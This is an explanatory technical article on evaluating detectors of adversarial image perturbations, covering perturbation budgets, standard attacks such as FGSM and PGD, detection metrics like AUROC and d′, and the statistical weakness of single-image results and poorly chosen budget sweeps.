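# How the perturbation budget and the choice of test images affect reported detection of adversarial examples

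## Adversarial examples, detectors and the settings a study must choose

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph and the model is an image classifier, a program that gives each picture a label such as "cat" or "truck". The classifier labels the original correctly and the altered copy incorrectly, though a person comparing the two sees little or no difference. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) gave an early formal statement of the problem, which is to find the smallest change to an image's pixels that makes the classifier return a chosen label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that an attacker can find such changes with little computation.

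One defense against adversarial examples is to train classifiers that resist them. Another is to leave the classifier alone and add a detector, a second program that examines each input and flags the ones that look altered. How well a detector performs in a test depends heavily on choices the testers make beforehand: how large a change the attacker may make, which images the attacker starts from, and which method makes the change.

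### How large a change

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. Researchers usually divide these by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels and therefore 3,072 numbers. An attack changes some or all of these numbers, and two common measures express the size of the change as a single value. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one number. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) defines both and states that no such distance perfectly measures how similar two images look to people.

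The perturbation budget, written ε, is a cap on that size. In L∞, a budget of 8/255 lets every number move up or down by as much as 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since it cannot go below zero. With a budget of 4/255, the value of 120 must stay between 116 and 124. The smallest useful budget is 1/255 because, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, an 8-bit image discards anything finer.

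Studies write the same budget as 8/255, 0.031 or 8, depending on how they scale pixels. Some budgets are harder to convert. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, but they had already rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their 0.1 does not equal 25.5 levels out of 255.

Changing each value in an image by three per cent does damage because the L∞ norm limits the size of each change but not the number of changes. Goodfellow and colleagues explain this with a linear model, which multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and the weights have average size m, the total moves by ε·m·n. For a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, the total moves by about 96m, whereas turning one typical value from fully dark to fully bright would move it by only about m.

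An L2 budget limits the combined size of all the changes. Moving all 3,072 numbers by 8 levels gives an L2 size of about 1.74, well over the usual budget of 0.5 for these images. Spread evenly, a budget of 0.5 lets each number change by a little over 2 levels.

### Attacks that fill a budget and attacks that don't

Two definitions of an adversarial example are in use, and they lead to different kinds of attack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as any wrongly classified image within distance ε of a correctly classified original, so the attack needs a budget, ε. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) defines the adversarial perturbation as the smallest change that alters the label, so the size of the perturbation is a result of the attack.

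FGSM, the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues, is of the first kind. For each pixel value, it finds the direction that raises the classifier's loss (the measure of error used in training) and moves the value by ε in that direction, using the whole budget in one step.

PGD, projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the attack starts from a random point within the budget, and after each step it brings any value more than ε from the original back within that limit. On CIFAR-10, the paper used 7 steps of 2 levels under a budget of 8. PGD tries to maximise the loss within the budget rather than just cause a wrong label, so it continues after the classifier has already failed. BIM, the basic iterative method, is nearly the same procedure without the random start.

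AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, runs four attacks in a row and passes to each one only the images on which the earlier ones failed. The first two are variants of PGD that choose their own step sizes. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier. The last, Square Attack, searches at random within the budget and needs only the classifier's outputs. When the classifier has no special training, few images reach the later attacks, so in practice the first PGD variant produces most of AutoAttack's adversarial examples. Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, found that ordinary PGD alone fooled such a network on 99% of CIFAR-10 images.

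DeepFool searches for the smallest change to an image that switches its label. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, calculates where the nearest decision boundary (the surface where the label switches) would be, and moves the image there. It repeats this until the label changes. Enlarging the final change by 2% takes the image just past the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM, using the smallest ε at which FGSM fooled the classifier on 90% of images. DeepFool's changes were about 5 times smaller on average, and more than 10 times smaller on ImageNet, a large collection of full-size photographs.

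The Carlini-Wagner (C&W) attack minimises the sum of the size of the change to the image and a penalty that falls to zero once the classifier errs. It then searches for the smallest weight on the penalty that still produces an error. An optional confidence setting requires the wrong label to score higher by a margin, which takes a larger change.

FGSM, PGD and all of AutoAttack except FAB use a fixed budget, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are minimum-norm attacks, which don't take ε as an input. An attack's name doesn't always show which kind a study ran. For example, Mądry and colleagues list a "CW" attack among their tests, but they ran PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss function at the usual budget of 8.

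### From a score to a decision

A detector computes a detection score for each image. In this report, a higher score means the image is more suspicious. Whoever runs the detector picks a threshold, and the detector flags every image that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more attacked images but also raises more false alarms on clean ones.

Detectors differ mainly in where the score comes from:

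- Pixel statistics: Lorenz and colleagues split the image into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform and train a simple classifier to recognise the traces of an attack in their strengths.
- Internal activations: the detector takes the numbers that the classifier's own layers produce on the way to a label, and measures how unusual they are. The Fourier method also works on these.
- Reconstruction: a network that has learned to reproduce clean images redraws the input, and the score is the error in the copy.
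- Repeated noisy predictions: the classifier runs many times with some randomness in the input or the network, and the score measures how much the answers disagree.

For the last kind, *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard way to split the entropy (a measure of spread) of the averaged prediction into two parts. These are the average entropy of the single predictions and the mutual information, which is zero when all the predictions agree and grows as they diverge. The paper covers uncertainty in general, not attacks, but either quantity can serve as a detection score.

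Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, divide detectors in another way, by their training data. Supervised detectors train on both clean and attacked images, while unsupervised detectors train only on clean ones. The developers of a supervised detector have therefore usually chosen a perturbation budget for the training attacks before anyone chooses one for the test.

### Measuring separation

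Suppose a detector gives these scores to five clean images and to the attacked copy of each. The numbers are invented.

| Source image | Clean score | Attacked score | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 10 | 65 | +55 |
| Frog | 20 | 45 | +25 |
| Ship | 30 | 75 | +45 |
| Deer | 40 | 35 | −5 |
| Truck | 50 | 55 | +5 |
| Mean | 30 | 55 | +25 |

The paired difference is the attacked image's score minus its source image's score. It measures how much the attack changed the score of each image. The attack raised the cat's score by 55 and lowered the deer's by 5. A detector in use doesn't have the source image, so it has to rely on the attacked image's score alone.

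The spread of scores therefore matters, and d′ (read "d prime") accounts for it by dividing the gap between the two mean scores by the standard deviation the two sets of scores share. Here the gap is 25 and each column has a standard deviation of about 15.8, so d′ is about 1.6. If both the clean and the attacked scores were twice as spread out, the same gap would give a d′ of only about 0.8.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attacked image higher than a randomly chosen clean one. For example, five attacked and five clean images make 25 pairs, and if the attacked image scores higher in 22 of them, the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. A detector that guessed at random would get 0.5.

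AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a working detector uses only one. A study can instead fix the false positive rate, which is the share of clean images the detector flags, and report the share of attacked images it catches at that rate. With a threshold of 40, the detector flags one of the five clean images (the truck), a false positive rate of 20%, and catches four of the five attacked images, a detection rate of 80%. Real systems need a much lower false positive rate, and observing a rate of even 1% takes at least a hundred clean images.

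Another measure is the false positive rate at 95% detection, the share of clean images the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch at least 95% of attacked images. Catching four of the five attacked images here would give only 80% detection, so the detector must catch all five, including the deer, which scores 35. With the threshold below 35, the detector also flags two of the five clean images, the deer and the truck, so the false positive rate is 40%.

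None of these measures shows whether the attack fooled the classifier. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images that the classifier gets wrong. Lorenz and colleagues multiply it by the share of attacks the detector misses to get the attack success rate under detection. If all five attacks above fooled the classifier, this rate is 20% at a threshold of 40, because the detector misses only the deer. With the same detector results, the rate would be zero if the classifier still labelled the altered deer "deer".

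### Budget, images and attack

Every one of those numbers belongs to a particular budget, a particular set of images and a particular attack.

Many studies adopt a default budget. The most influential default comes from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of classifiers trained to withstand attack. It set the L∞ budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and at 4/255 for ImageNet. These values came from earlier work that aimed to keep changes small enough to preserve the true label. Mądry and colleagues had already used the same budget for CIFAR-10 in 2017. Other studies then adopted RobustBench's settings. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021), for instance, tests leading defences at 8/255 with the leaderboard's default attack parameters.

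Detection studies also use these budgets, but not always for the same images. *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared its own detector with four earlier ones at 4/255 on a hundred-class portion of ImageNet. It also used 4/255 on CIFAR-10, where RobustBench allows 8/255. A more basic problem is that classifier leaderboards use a large budget to make the test hard, but a larger change also gives a detector more to find. Lorenz and colleagues object to 8/255 for this reason and call it unrealistically strong.

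Studies vary more in their choice of test images. Croce and Hein attacked the whole CIFAR-10 test set but only 1,000 ImageNet images. Lorenz and colleagues drew 1,500 images at random for each attack, while Wang and colleagues made 1,000 attacked images per attack and matched them with an equal number of clean ones. Studies also differ in which attacked images they keep. Granese and colleagues discard those that fail to fool the classifier, so their detection figures describe only successful attacks. Some demonstrations use a single image, which gives a paired difference but no information about false alarms.

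Besides naming the attack, a study must specify its norm, the number and size of its steps, and whether it is targeted (aimed at one chosen wrong label) or untargeted (aimed at any wrong label). Wang and colleagues ran their iterative attacks for 10 steps of size 2. The attacker's knowledge also matters. In their main comparison, the attacker had full access to the classifier but no knowledge of the detector. This is an easier test for a detector than a detector-aware attack, which tries to fool both.

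## What a result from one image at one budget can show

*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) tests its detector on one photograph attacked at one strength, a familiar picture of vegetables called "peppers" that comes with MATLAB. The detector needs no training and works without the classifier. It converts the image to grey and computes a score, which is roughly the sum of the squared differences between neighbouring pixels divided by the sum of the squared pixel values. In a natural photograph, neighbouring pixels differ sharply mainly at the edges of objects. The attacks FGSM and PGD spread fine noise over the whole picture, so they should raise the score.

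Corbino attacked a photograph of peppers at 16/255, four times RobustBench's ImageNet budget. SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, labelled the clean photograph "bell pepper", the FGSM version "doormat", and the version made with 20 steps of PGD "maraca". Corbino also made a control image by adding a slow wave of light and dark to the photograph. The wave was as strong as the attacks but had no fine detail.

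| Version of peppers | Detection score | Ratio to clean |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0229 | 1 |
| Smooth wave | 0.0228 | 0.99 |
| PGD | 0.0445 | 1.94 |
| FGSM | 0.0937 | 4.09 |

These scores use the simplest of four ways to estimate the differences between pixels. The most elaborate, which Corbino calls order 8, raised the ratios to 2.23 for PGD and 5.05 for FGSM.

The experiment shows that an attack can change the detector's score, and that on this photograph the score goes up. In the control, a smooth change of the same strength left the score almost unchanged, so the detector responds to fine noise rather than to the size of the change. PGD changed the score less than FGSM did, although it led SqueezeNet to give the wrong label a probability close to 1.

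Corbino also concludes that "a single threshold flags either attack". That is correct for these four images, since a threshold of 0.03 would flag the two attacked copies and pass the other two. But a useful threshold also has to pass other clean photographs, and the fine detail in a picture of gravel or fur could raise its score. Corbino's method calls for setting the threshold on a separate collection of clean images, but the paper reports no such collection, so readers can't tell how many clean photographs would score above 0.0445.

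A result at a single budget also doesn't show how detection changes with the budget. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tested two detection scores at ten budgets and found that, as the budget grew, one generally got better at separating attacked images from clean ones, while the other often got worse.

One paper isn't enough to show that a practice is common. *SpectralDefense* (2021), which Corbino names as the closest earlier detector, made an attacked copy of every correctly classified image and trained a simple classifier on the results.

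### A shift in every pair can leave the groups overlapping

Suppose that clean images have detection scores with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and that an attack adds exactly 2 to every image's score. Each attacked copy then scores higher than its source image, so a chart of the pairs would make detection look flawless.

The detector would still be poor, because a score of 13 could belong to a clean image or to an attacked image that scored 11 before the attack. The attacked scores have a mean of 12, which is 2 above the clean mean, and the same standard deviation of 4, so d′ is 2/4, or 0.5.

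The AUROC is the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than an unrelated clean one. The gap between their scores averages 2, and because both scores vary, it has a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), about 5.66. If the scores follow a bell curve, the AUROC is Φ(2/5.66), or about 0.64, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z. For any two bell curves of equal width, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2).

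The detector looks even worse at a fixed false positive rate. A threshold of about 16.6 flags 5% of clean images and only 13% of attacked ones. Raising the threshold to about 19.3 lowers the false positive rate to 1%, but the detector then catches about 3% of attacked images.

Some statistics, such as the paired t-test, hide this weakness. The test compares the average paired difference with the standard deviation of those differences, which can be tiny even when the scores themselves vary widely. If clean and attacked scores have the same standard deviation and a correlation of ρ, the ratio of the average difference to this standard deviation is d′/√(2(1 − ρ)). With ρ at 0.99, a d′ of 0.5 gives a ratio of 3.5. Paired differences are appropriate for comparing two attacks on the same images, but they don't measure how well a detector works.

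Ratios such as Corbino's have the same problem. Suppose that PGD multiplied every image's score by 1.94 and FGSM by 4.09, as they did with peppers. (In practice the factor would vary from image to image.) The AUROC for each attack would then depend only on how much clean images' scores vary. The table below assumes that the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve. A "2.7-fold" spread means that an image one standard deviation above the median scores 2.7 times the median.

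| Spread of clean scores | AUROC for PGD | AUROC for FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 1.35-fold | 0.94 | above 0.99 |
| 1.65-fold | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 2.7-fold | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The peppers result fits every row equally well. The ratios are larger at order 8 than at the simplest setting, but the result also can't show that order 8 detects more attacks, because the higher order may spread out the clean scores too.

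### Running the attack again on the same image

Because PGD starts from a random point, a researcher can run it 100 times on one photograph and get 100 slightly different copies. Error bars based on the standard deviation of their scores would show how much the attack varies from run to run, but the sample would still contain only one photograph.

Suppose attacked scores have standard deviation b between images and w between runs on the same image. With m images and r runs on each, the standard error of the mean attacked score is √(b²/m + w²/(mr)). More runs per image reduce only the second term.

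If b = 4, as in the example above, and w = 0.3, a hundred runs on one image give a standard error of 4.0. One run on each of a hundred images takes the same number of attacks and gives a standard error of 0.4. A researcher who forgot the variation between images would divide 0.3 by √100 and report 0.03 for the first experiment, which is more than a hundred times too small.

Corbino's versions of FGSM and PGD have no random element, so repeating them on the same image gives identical scores. The paper describes its values as exactly reproducible, and they should be, but this doesn't show whether a different photograph would give similar scores.

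Repeated runs on one image can show how much a procedure's randomness affects its results. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (2020) applied 100 random transformations to one attacked image to compare how steady two detection scores were. Its evidence that the detector worked came from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### How many images a claim needs

If a detector's true false positive rate is p, the chance that n clean images raise no alarms is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95% upper confidence limit on the false positive rate. Supporting a claim that the rate is at most 1% therefore takes about 300 clean images with no alarms, and a claim of at most 0.1% takes about 3,000.

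The approximation fails for very small samples, but the exact formula still works. If none of 20 clean images raises an alarm, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 14%. With one clean image, it could be as high as 95%. Both limits assume that the researcher fixed the threshold beforehand. A researcher who picks the threshold after seeing the clean image's score can set it so that the image raises no alarm.

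The bound helps interpret claims of zero false alarms. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported that its method didn't flag a single benign image in any test. The method's design already made false alarms unlikely, and how much the result adds to that depends on the number of benign images tested. Zero false alarms in 100 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, while zero in 10,000 is compatible with a rate of up to only about 0.03%.

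For AUROC, the usual tool is a formula that Hanley and McNeil published in 1982. Write A for the AUROC, a for the number of attacked images and c for the number of clean ones. The squared standard error is

[A(1 − A) + (a − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (c − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (ac).

Q₁ is the probability that two random attacked images both score higher than one random clean image, which Hanley and McNeil approximated as A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the probability that one random attacked image scores higher than two random clean images, approximately 2A²/(1 + A). The formula includes these terms because each image takes part in many comparisons. Twenty images of each kind make 400 pairs, but one unusual clean image affects 20 of them, so the pairs carry much less information than 400 independent trials would.

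With an AUROC of 0.90, Q₁ is about 0.818 and Q₂ about 0.853, which gives the following:

| Images of each kind | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.051 | 0.80 to 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.023 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| 500 | 0.010 | 0.88 to 0.92 |

Twenty images of each kind are too few to distinguish a mediocre detector from a nearly perfect one. *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) notes that the original formula tends to understate the variance, and replaces ac in the denominator with (a − 1)(c − 1). This raises the first standard error to 0.054 and barely changes the last.

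The formula also fails at an AUROC of 1, where it gives a standard error of zero for any sample size, even ten images. The 3/n bound is a better guide there.

Published sample sizes vary. Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2019), in *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, collected 128 clean images and 100 attacked ones for each combination of attack and classifier. They reported accuracy, but an AUROC of 0.90 from a sample of that size would have a standard error of about 0.02, so a gap of 0.01 between two such studies would mean very little. *Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019) used 1,000 clean images and their attacked copies, which it describes as a relatively small set. That is enough for a fairly precise AUROC, but the experiment used FGSM at only one budget, 0.01.

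### Resampling by source image

Hanley and McNeil's formula treats the images as independent, which is often false in detection studies. The clean set may include the originals of the attacked images, and researchers may attack each photograph several times.

*Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017), for example, used 6,000 attacked images for each dataset, but these were six versions each of only 1,000 source images. If the source strongly influences the score, the six versions give largely the same information. A standard correction divides the number of attacked images by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of versions per source and ρ is the correlation between their scores. With a correlation of 0.9, the 6,000 images would give an estimate of the average attacked score about as precise as one from 1,091 unrelated images. With a correlation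 of 0.5, the equivalent number is about 1,714.

Bootstrapping doesn't require estimating that correlation. In an ordinary bootstrap, the researcher draws images at random from the test set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original. The researcher then recalculates the AUROC, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

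For attacked images, the researcher should draw source images and include each one's clean score and the scores of all its attacked versions. If a source is drawn twice, all its scores count twice. Drawing the 6,000 attacked images separately would treat six versions of one photograph as six different photographs, making the range too narrow.

It also matters that each clean image is drawn together with its attacked copies. If a sample contains many photographs with high clean scores, their attacked scores will probably be high too, and the two effects partly cancel in the AUROC. Drawing clean and attacked images separately removes this correlation and can make the range too wide. It is hard to guess which error will be larger in a given study, but drawing whole sources avoids both.

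*Feature Squeezing* used half its images to train the detector and the other half to validate it. In any such split, all versions of a photograph should go on the same side, or the detector will be tested on photographs it was trained on.

### What single images are good for

One image is enough to prove that something can happen. Goodfellow and colleagues' altered panda showed that FGSM could fool a strong classifier. *Panda or not Panda?* (2023), an interactive teaching tool, uses FGSM as its first demonstration partly because that picture had become so well known.

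One image can also refute a general claim. For example, a single clean photograph that scores above the detection threshold disproves the claim that a detector never raises false alarms.

Familiar images are also useful for checking code. Peppers comes with MATLAB, the software behind Corbino's detector is open source, and the attacks use no randomness. Anyone who rebuilds the experiment should therefore get 0.0229 for the clean photograph and 0.0445 after PGD. If the numbers differ, there is probably a mistake, perhaps in how the code resizes the image or scales its pixels.

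A single image can show readers what a detector measures before the real test begins. In *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps*, Amirian, Schwenker and Stadelmann (2022) began with a few pictures in which an attack made the classifier respond to a wider area of the image. One showed a submarine that the classifier recognised from an object in the background even before any attack, which illustrates how unusual a single picture can be. They then ran FGSM on 50,014 ImageNet photographs. The clean and attacked scores overlapped somewhat, but at a false positive rate of 1% the detector caught 95.4% of the attacked images.

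The larger test can also show results that could not be predicted from the illustration. Kumar (2018), in *A general metric for identifying adversarial images*, used one handwritten "2" from MNIST, a collection of small grey images of digits, to illustrate a detector. The detector splits an image into layers that carry progressively less of the picture, and an attack on the "2" greatly changed the layers that carry almost none of it. Kumar then set thresholds on clean training images to give a false positive rate of 10%. The detector caught every attacked digit at budgets from 0.01 to 0.3. On CIFAR-10 it caught between 78% and 90% of attacked images, depending on the attack and the budget.

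Some differences between clean and attacked images appear only across many images. Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, compared a classifier's internal activations for 50,000 clean and 4,000 attacked images. Along the directions in which activations vary most, the attacked images were clustered more tightly than the clean ones, but the activations of any single attacked image resembled those of an ordinary clean image. Li and Li therefore treated each image as a collection of pixels and calculated statistics within it.

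Results from a large test set can also depend on peculiarities of the dataset. In *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) illustrated their detector with randomly chosen pairs of clean and attacked images, then measured it on three datasets. The detector's AUROC against an attack made in many small steps was 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on MNIST. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) later attributed the MNIST result largely to border pixels, which are almost always black in clean digits.

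## Setting up a budget sweep and predicting its shape

A budget sweep repeats one detection test at several values of the perturbation budget ε and plots the results against ε. A simple model predicts the curve's shape, which helps in choosing which budgets to test. If the measured curve differs from the prediction, the difference is a clue to how the score or the attack works.

### The linear prediction

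If a detection score varies smoothly with the pixel values, a small enough change shifts it roughly in proportion to the size of the change, because a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) made this argument about a classifier's loss. The loss's gradient lists how quickly the loss changes with each pixel value, and the strongest L∞ attack raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. This estimate is exact only for tiny changes, but the paper's experiments suggested that the linear part dominates in practice.

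The same reasoning applies to any smooth detection score. It suits FGSM best because FGSM pushes each value in the same direction at every budget, changing only the size of the push.

The clean images are the same at every budget, so the spread of their scores stays fixed. Suppose also that, at a given budget, the attack adds about the same amount to every score. Then d′ is proportional to ε, and the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), as before. A threshold with a 1% false positive rate is 2.33 standard deviations above the clean mean, so the detection rate is Φ(d′ − 2.33).

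Starting from a d′ of 3 at 8/255, the model gives these values:

| Budget | d′ | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 6 | above 0.99 | above 99% |
| 8/255 | 3 | 0.98 | 75% |
| 4/255 | 1.5 | 0.86 | 20% |
| 2/255 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 6% |
| 1/255 | 0.375 | 0.60 | 3% |

As the budget shrinks, the detection rate falls much faster than the AUROC. Going from 8/255 to 4/255 lowers the AUROC by only 0.13, but the detector goes from catching three attacks in four to one in five. Over that range, the average attacked score drops below the threshold at about 6.2/255, and the detection rate changes fastest around there.

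In practice, an attack shifts some scores more than others, which spreads out the attacked scores as ε grows. If the standard deviation of the shift is half its mean, and the shift is unrelated to the clean score, the AUROC at 8/255 is 0.93 instead of 0.98. No budget can raise it above 0.98, because the attack moves about 2% of scores in the wrong direction. Several competing versions of d′ exist for groups with unequal spreads (Das and Geisler, 2020, *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures*). The version that divides the difference in means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations keeps the AUROC formula correct for normally distributed scores.

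Some scores shift in proportion to ε². Corbino's detector, for example, adds up squared differences between neighbouring pixels. If the attack's noise is unrelated to the picture, the terms proportional to ε mostly cancel over the whole image, leaving the ε² terms. Halving the budget then divides the shift by four. FGSM at 16/255 multiplied the peppers photograph's score by 4.09, so under this rule it should multiply the score by about 1.8 at 8/255 and 1.2 at 4/255.

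To see which rule fits, a researcher can convert each measured AUROC to d′ with √2·Φ⁻¹(AUROC) and plot d′ against ε. A straight line through the origin supports the linear model. The conversion is unreliable when AUROC is close to 1, because a small error in AUROC produces a large error in d′. For example, AUROCs of 0.99 and 0.999 correspond to d′ values of 3.3 and 4.4.

### The same ε on a larger image

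The total change that an L∞ budget allows grows with the number of values in the image. If all n values change by ε, the L2 norm of the change is ε√n. At 8/255 the norm is 1.7 for a 32×32 colour image, as before, and 12.2 for a 224×224 one, which has 150,528 values. Even at 4/255, the norm for the larger image can reach 6.1. An L2 budget of 0.5 on a CIFAR-10 image allows the same average change per value as an L2 budget of 3.5 on a 224×224 image.

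Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use this conversion to set comparable budgets and show that it keeps the average ratio of image to noise constant, so the two attacked images may look equally noisy to a person. The effect on the classifier, however, grows with √n. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument implied growth in proportion to n, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that a layer with more inputs typically has smaller weights. They proved the √n growth for networks before training and found experimentally that the dependence on image size persists afterwards.

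A detector that pools evidence from the whole image can also perform better with more pixels, although neighbouring pixels are too similar to count as independent evidence. Lorenz and colleagues found that their detector detected FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack attacks more easily as images grew from 32 to 128 pixels a side. A d′ measured on CIFAR-10 is therefore a poor predictor of d′ on ImageNet at the same ε.

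### Where the linear model fails

Some scores have a ceiling. The entropy of a prediction over ten classes can't exceed about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), and a probability can't exceed 1. Near the ceiling, a larger budget adds little to the score, and d′ levels off. This plateau doesn't always hurt detection, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

Performance measures have ceilings too, so a plateau in accuracy doesn't show that the detector's scores have stopped rising. The linear model predicts such a plateau, since at a large enough budget nearly every attacked image scores above the threshold. In *MixDefense* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2021), the noise-based detector's accuracy levelled off at no less than 97% once the L∞ budget passed about 7 levels.

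Scores that measure closeness to a decision boundary can rise and then fall as the perturbation budget grows. Suppose an image reaches the boundary after a change of 1/255, and a larger attack keeps pushing it in the same direction. At 2/255, the attacked image is as far past the boundary as the source image was from it, so the two get the same score. At 8/255, the attacked image is seven times as far from the boundary as the source, so it looks less suspicious than the source.

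One of the two scores in *A Few Large Shifts* often got worse as the budget grew, perhaps because it includes the entropy of the classifier's prediction. The entropy term is meant to give more weight to images near the decision boundary, and without it the score's AUROC against PGD fell from 0.99 to 0.59. But a larger PGD attack tends to make the classifier more confident in the wrong label, which lowers the entropy.

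Rounding pixel values matters most at small budgets. Attacks usually treat these values as continuous, but an ordinary image file stores only whole levels. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* notes that rounding rarely affects FGSM at ε = 0.1, about 25 levels, but could undo the much smaller changes made by its own attacks. The paper therefore counted successes only after rounding. An L2 budget of 0.1 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image moves each value by 0.46 levels, so rounding to the nearest level would erase the attack. A budget of ε = 0.01 is 2.55 levels, which rounding can turn into 3, slightly over the limit.

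*Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) describes the gap between continuous and whole-number images in detail, and *DMS* (2024) reduces the damage from rounding by using the gradient to choose which way to round each value. A detection study has another reason to round. If the clean images contain only whole-number pixel values and the attacked ones contain fractions, a detector could learn to recognise the fractions. It would then seem to work at tiny budgets but fail once the attacked images were saved as ordinary files.

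An attack that stops early doesn't use the extra budget. DeepFool stops once the label changes, so if most labels change within 2/255, raising a cap from 4/255 to 8/255 will have almost no effect. A version of PGD that stops at the first wrong label has the same problem.

For DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, Yang and colleagues ran each attack once, sorted the attacked images by the size of the change, and plotted accuracy against that size. The result isn't a budget sweep in the usual sense, because different points on the curve describe different images. The images with large changes are the ones on which the classifier was hard to fool.

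### Which budgets to test

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends plotting the full curve across budgets, because results at a few chosen budgets may not reflect a classifier's overall behaviour. This also applies to detectors, but the spacing of the budgets matters.

*A Few Large Shifts* used ten evenly spaced budgets from 0.01 to 0.1, or 2.55 to 25.5 levels. For the detector in the table above, nine of those budgets would give AUROCs between 0.91 and 1.00, and only the smallest would show a clear weakness. Repeatedly doubling the budget from 1/255 to 16/255 takes five tests instead of ten and covers the range where performance changes most. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) chose 4/255 as its main budget because a strong detector had done notably worse there than at 8/255 and 16/255.

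*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends raising the budget until the attack succeeds on every image. If an attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some images, the researcher probably applied it incorrectly. The paper also describes a shortcut for plotting attack success by searching for the smallest successful budget for each image. A detection curve still needs an attacked copy of every image at every budget, because the detector has to score each copy.

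The sweep should extend down to budgets at which the attack mostly fails. Attacks with smaller budgets are harder to detect but fool the classifier less often, so the budget that is worst for the defender usually lies somewhere in the middle. The next table combines the detection rates above with invented attack success rates, assuming that the detector is equally likely to miss successful and failed attacks.

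| Budget | Attack success rate | Detection rate | Attack success rate under detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 99% | 75% | 25% |
| 4/255 | 90% | 20% | 72% |
| 2/255 | 50% | 6% | 47% |
| 1/255 | 20% | 3% | 19% |

An attacker who could choose the budget would use 4/255, the worst case, where nearly three-quarters of attacks succeed. A study that tested only 8/255 would report a quarter of attacks succeeding.

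Choosing the budget by attack success alone can hide this. For its L2 test, *A Few Large Shifts* used a budget of 0.6, the first that reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero, although a budget of 0.2 had already reduced it to 6%. The combined detector had an AUROC of 0.98 at 0.6, and the linear model predicts about 0.75 at 0.2. The true figure could be higher, since one of the detector's two components often does better at small budgets, but confirming that would require a test at 0.2.

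Very small budgets may produce too few successful attacks to measure detection. Yang and colleagues tested 30 budgets and dropped any that produced fewer than 100 successful attacks. A study that drops budgets for this reason should still plot the attack success rate at those budgets, so that readers can see why the detection curve ends.

### Whether to scale the step size

Iterative attacks such as PGD also need a step size at each budget, which can be a fixed fraction of ε. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) used ε/4, the same ratio as Mądry and colleagues' step of 2 levels for a budget of 8. If the number of steps is also fixed, the total distance the attack can move is the same multiple of ε at every budget.

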